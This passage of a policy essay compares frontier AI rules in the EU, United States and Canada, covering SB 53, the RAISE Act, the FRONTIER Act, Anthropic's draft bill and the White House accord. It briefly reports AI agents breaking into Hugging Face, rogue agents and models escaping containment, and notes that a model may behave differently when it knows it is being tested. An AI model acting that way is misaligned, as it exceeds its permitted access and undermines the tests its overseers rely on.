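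The European Commission (2025) accepted that putting fundamental rights into product safety law "might appear as a new challenge", but said it had asked the standards bodies to gather expertise on rights and include a wide range of participants. Defenders of the system add that legislators have already decided that AI must not discriminate unlawfully, and that courts will decide what counts as discrimination. They say the committee's engineers only have to settle how to measure a system's behaviour, so that courts and regulators have reliable figures.

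This division works for some questions. Engineers can decide how many test cases a provider needs, or how to report uncertainty in the results, without deciding anything about rights. But the method they choose can determine whether a system looks fair.

Suppose that half of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example were men and half were women, and that 60 of the men and 40 of the women were suitable. The tool shortlists 70 men and 70 women, including 54 of the suitable men and 28 of the suitable women. If the standard requires providers to compare the share of each sex that the tool shortlists, the result is 14% for both and the tool looks fair. If it requires them to compare the share of suitable applicants that the tool shortlists, the result is 90% for men and 70% for women. The tool is the same in both cases, and a suitable woman is three times as likely as a suitable man to lose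 her chance of an interview.

A standard could require providers to report both figures and leave the judgement to regulators and courts. Engineers would then not have to decide a question of rights, but firms would get less of the certainty they want from a standard. There is the same tension in the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting the law. It is hard to write a precise test for an "appropriate" level of accuracy without interpreting that word.

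## Frontier AI rules in the United States and elsewhere, and the argument over what to settle now

American lawmakers have mostly left the hardest question about frontier AI, how much risk is too much, to the companies that build the models. California did this first and New York largely followed. Congress is considering a bill that would pass part of the question to a new federal office, and the White House has negotiated voluntary commitments with six companies.

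| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who answers the open questions | If the answer is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Each developer | Duties apply anyway |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Each developer, and a state office that can write rules | Developers' duties apply anyway |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Not passed | A new federal office and private verifiers | Developers must still publish frameworks, but needn't hire a verifier |
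| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | Evaluators that certify themselves | No deadline to miss |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The six companies | No penalty |
| Canada's AI and Data Act | Died in January 2025 | The government, by regulation | The main duties would have covered no system |

### Rules that each company writes for itself

California's *SB 53* became law on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

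Such a developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But the developer chooses the tests and decides which results would stop a release.

California leaves the hard safety questions to the companies it regulates. Unlike a company's testing plan under the 1976 medical device law, a safety framework in California doesn't need approval. The state can penalise a company for breaking the commitments in its framework, but not for making weak ones.

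Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon, and another promises only to consider the test results before release. Both then release models that fail the same test. The first company could face a penalty of up to $1 million, while the second has kept its promise, so lawyers have a reason to recommend vague promises. The penalty is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so reputation is probably a stronger pressure.

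Publication has some value because customers, rivals and legislators can compare the frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The FCC's radio exposure limits had no such scheduled review.

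Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* proposes testing rules like these by whether a regulator can judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. SB 53 passes this test for simple duties, such as reporting serious incidents on time, but fails it on how much risk is acceptable. The article also argues that when no official standard exists, companies' own documents tend to define what the law means in practice, because courts have nothing else to refer to. If so, the first frameworks could influence later rules much as the industry's first draft influenced the American wiretap standard.

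New York's legislators initially went further, passing a RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That phrase is about as open as the one that caused so much trouble in American chemicals law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December but complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). By then she had agreed changes with the legislature, which she signed on March 27, 2026.

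The amended law drops the prohibition and follows California's approach. The law firm Davis Polk says large developers must publish and follow their own frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Hochul's complaint was reasonable, but New York responded by letting each company set its own limit on risk instead of writing a more specific one into the law.

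A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California has no equivalent. The office's rules could eventually set a common minimum standard. But if the law only permits rules and doesn't require them, the office may never write any, as often happened at the US Interior Department. The developers' own duties still start on January 1, 2027, whether or not the office has written any rules.

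### A federal bill with three deadlines

The main proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. In early September it was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

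The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to finish three sets of rules, covering minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, the licensing of private verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework trigger further duties. The rules would very probably be late, because the Under Secretary would have to use ordinary notice and comment, which usually takes much longer than 180 days. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". The office could charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

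If the framework rule came late, the harm would be limited. The bill itself lists what a framework must include, and a large developer would have to publish and follow one within a year of the law's passage even if the Under Secretary had written nothing. The developer would also have to hire an independent auditor to check that it was following the framework. Without the rule, the bill would work like SB 53 with an annual audit.

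A late licensing rule would matter much more. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Their one-year deadline would start only when the Under Secretary first licensed a verifier with room for a client. Without a licensing rule, the Under Secretary could not license any verifiers, so the duty to hire one would not take effect.

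Suppose the law passes on March 1, 2027. If the licensing rule is issued on time that August and the first licence follows in three months, developers must have verifiers by November 2028. If the rule takes two years, the deadline moves to June 2030. The EU's security requirements for radio equipment likewise did not apply until the European Commission wrote its delegated act.

Developers might welcome such a delay, but companies that hoped to sell verification would lose business, which could make them plausible plaintiffs against an agency that is late. Most deferred safety rules have no businesses that would profit from their being issued. These companies would want a licensing system, though not necessarily a strict one.

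The bill also partly defines how much risk is too much. It accepts safeguards if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $20 billion, and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion in damage. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the expected damage is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 3% it is $30 billion and the model fails. No current test can reliably distinguish 1% from 3%, so the result depends almost entirely on how somebody chooses to estimate the risk.

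Congress would leave that choice mainly to the verifiers. Each would propose a plan with its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate before granting a licence. Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and could lose their licences if models they had approved proved unacceptable. But the bill would protect them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless an injured person could prove willful misconduct.

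The Under Secretary would have to review the framework rules every year and the size thresholds every two years, but the LessWrong post points out that the office could only raise the thresholds. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. That model would fall outside the law, and the office couldn't lower the threshold to cover it.

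Even without any of these rules, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. A court could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, an easier test for the government to meet than the "substantial evidence" that EPA needed for its asbestos ban.

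The bill's treatment of state law is one of the weaker parts of its interim arrangements. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. California might argue that SB 53 isn't new because it is already law, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names it as a target, along with the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The bill sets no later date for this provision, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, while the federal framework duty would start a year later. Large developers might therefore have no legal duty to follow a framework for up to a year. Congress could close that gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties began.

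Legislators can also learn while they are considering a bill. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, then pushed to add language to the bill on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16, 2026. It would require outside evaluators to check developers' models and practices. But Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define a safe model. He quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who expects evaluators to compete by offering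 the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

Commerce also couldn't block a model by its own order but would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the risk would have to be imminent and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

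This draft leaves an agency almost no rules to write, but it still defers the question of what a competent evaluation involves. It leaves that to evaluators and the developers who pay them, and sets no date for reconsidering it. It would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could fix a poor result. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argues that a federal law that overrides state ones should at least create a system "that can evolve in time".

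A good reason to limit an agency's power is that an official who could halt any model could use that power to punish a company for unrelated reasons. Hashim, a critic of the draft, thinks Anthropic wrote it with its own treatment by a "capricious executive branch" in mind. Still, EPA retreated for years after it lost the first asbestos case, which suggests that an agency may back away from restricting products if it must win a difficult court case to do so.

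Anthropic defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). It has since said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

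### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some.

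By December 31, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce a timetable for technical controls, meant partly to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

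The phrase "internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own. The companies are due to hire auditors a month before those standards have to exist, so an auditor could start work without any agreed standards to check against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on December 31 and receive its first report in 2028 without breaking its commitment.

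The accord carries no penalty for a missed date (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who will audit the auditors and calls this part of the deal a giant loophole (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements for auditors, but her question is fair.

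The accord's main advantage is speed. Companies could have auditors three months after signing, whereas a federal verification duty would take years. The accord might also become binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make it so. That possibility gives companies some reason to comply, but it is much less definite than a hammer clause, because nobody has said what would happen or when.

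Such terms can soften quickly, as they did in an earlier executive order. In May 2026 Politico published a draft that would have given the government 90 days to review new frontier models. Trump delayed signing after industry objections, and the order he signed in June allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. This is good evidence that industry influenced the order, but it isn't enough to establish capture, because 30 days might be enough for reviewers to finish their tests.

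### Canada's missing definition

The Canadian government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022. The bill's main duties applied to "high-impact" systems, but it left the definition of that term to later regulations. The government expected to need at least two years after the law passed to write those regulations, and no system would have counted as high-impact until it did.

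Critics from industry, labour organisations, civil society and universities complained that they couldn't judge a law whose main rules hadn't been written. In late 2023 the minister responsible proposed a list of seven kinds of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care and policing. The government could evidently have proposed a provisional list from the start, so that people had something specific to debate.

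The bill died when Parliament was suspended in January 2025, after the prime minister announced his resignation, so Just Security goes too far in concluding that this structure killed the Act. But the dispute over the Act's missing content helped keep the bill in committee for so long. Deferring questions, which legislators often do to get a bill passed, made this one harder to pass.

### The argument over when to settle the details

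Some people want broad duties first and detailed rules later. Anthropic took this position in a July 2025 proposal for transparency rules, arguing that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because model evaluation methods go out of date within months. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, likewise presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. Critics usually reply that companies will decide for themselves how to meet broad duties, and that a later regulator may find it hard to change practices a whole industry has adopted.

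Others want binding minimum standards now. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Hashim argues that the case for stronger American law has grown since the FRONTIER Act was introduced, because of incidents over the summer involving rogue AI agents. Opponents reply that nobody knows how to write a good minimum standard yet. That objection is stronger against a required test score than against a required audit or a power to halt a dangerous model, because audits and halting powers can be useful before the science of evaluation is settled.

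California has tested the case for waiting until measurement improves. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because it wasn't based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do. He then asked a group of experts for advice. They reported in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 three months later. This wait was much better than most of the delays at EPA or FDA, because it was short and the experts were gathering evidence during it. But SB 53 lacks several of SB 1047's stronger requirements, including that developers be able to shut a model down. Companies had lobbied hard against SB 1047, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from what was learned during the wait.

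The objections to federal audits are less clearly about evidence. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft. A burdensome audit could waste money if the tests are poor, but audits are also one of the main ways outsiders can find out whether the tests are poor.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell make a broader version of this reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argue that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can prevent governments from ever getting that evidence, because the companies control so much of it. They would start with rules that produce information, such as requiring companies to document models and report on risks. Bommasani and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, also want policy to both generate evidence and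 follow it. Someone who thinks measurement is too poor for detailed limits can therefore support SB 53's reporting duties today without contradiction.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether legislators will get another chance to legislate. A weak first law may do little harm if they can easily return to the subject, and they may learn something from it. But a first law that overrides the states and satisfies the public could last for decades, as the Toxic Substances Control Act did. Hashim worries about this with Anthropic's draft. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can answer that its rules could at least be revised without another vote in Congress.

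### How well the older cases fit

Frontier AI is changing much faster than chemicals or medical devices did. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that AI "time horizons" were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. At that rate, time horizons would grow about 22-fold during the EU's sixteen-month postponement, for example from eight hours to about 174 hours, which is more than four weeks of full-time work.

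| Delay | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Increase in task length if the trend holds |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days (FRONTIER Act rules) | 1.6 | 3-fold |
| 16 months (EU postponement) | 4.4 | 22-fold |
| 24 months (a slow but ordinary rulemaking) | 6.7 | 100-fold |

If this trend continued for seven years, the average time OSHA takes to issue a safety standard, the increase would be about ten million, which is mainly a reason not to extend the trend very far.

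These figures show how much AI's abilities could change while a rule is missing, but little about how much harm the public would suffer. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that can do 22 times as much programming isn't 22 times as likely to cause a disaster. Risk also depends on who can use a model, what safeguards it has and whether people are watching it. That risk could stay low for a long time and then rise sharply when a model gains one particular ability. The EU's postponement also didn't apply to its duties for frontier models.

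The same speed is a reason not to write a test into a statute. Suppose a law requires a test whose hardest task takes a person 32 hours, when the best models can manage eight-hour tasks. Models would reach the top of the test after two doublings, or about seven months. An outdated AI test might stop measuring anything useful, whereas workplace chemical limits from 1971 still measure the right thing, even where they are too lax.

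AI companies have an even greater information advantage over regulators than firms did in most of the older cases. Only the developer can see its unreleased models and internal tests, whereas EPA could sometimes check firms' claims against permits from state regulators. But outside researchers can test a released model more easily than they can inspect a coke oven. The law therefore matters most for models that companies use internally, and both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require reports on those.

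The small number of frontier AI developers is more encouraging. Six companies signed the White House accord, while the fallback in American air pollution law could have affected tens of thousands of facilities. An agency could get to know each developer well, and having few producers also made it easier to phase out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. But a few very rich companies can coordinate their lobbying easily, and each has a great deal to gain from it.

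Tests for frontier AI are much less mature than the standards that helped with infant products and phone chargers. If a model passes 300 independent safety trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. These figures assume that the trials resemble real use, but a model might behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Frontier AI is closer in this respect to metal-on-metal hip implants, whose faults a small trial could easily have missed.

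How a company releases a model affects whether people can reverse the harm it causes. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can keep a copy, and no emergency order will recover every copy. Even when a company can withdraw a model, some of the harm it has caused, such as a death or a stolen secret, is permanent.

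Carpenter and Grimmer argue for patience over irreversible decisions, but they assume that the product stays off the market while the regulator waits. None of the American measures makes developers hold back ordinary new models until the missing standards exist, so the argument supports delaying risky releases much better than delaying the rules.
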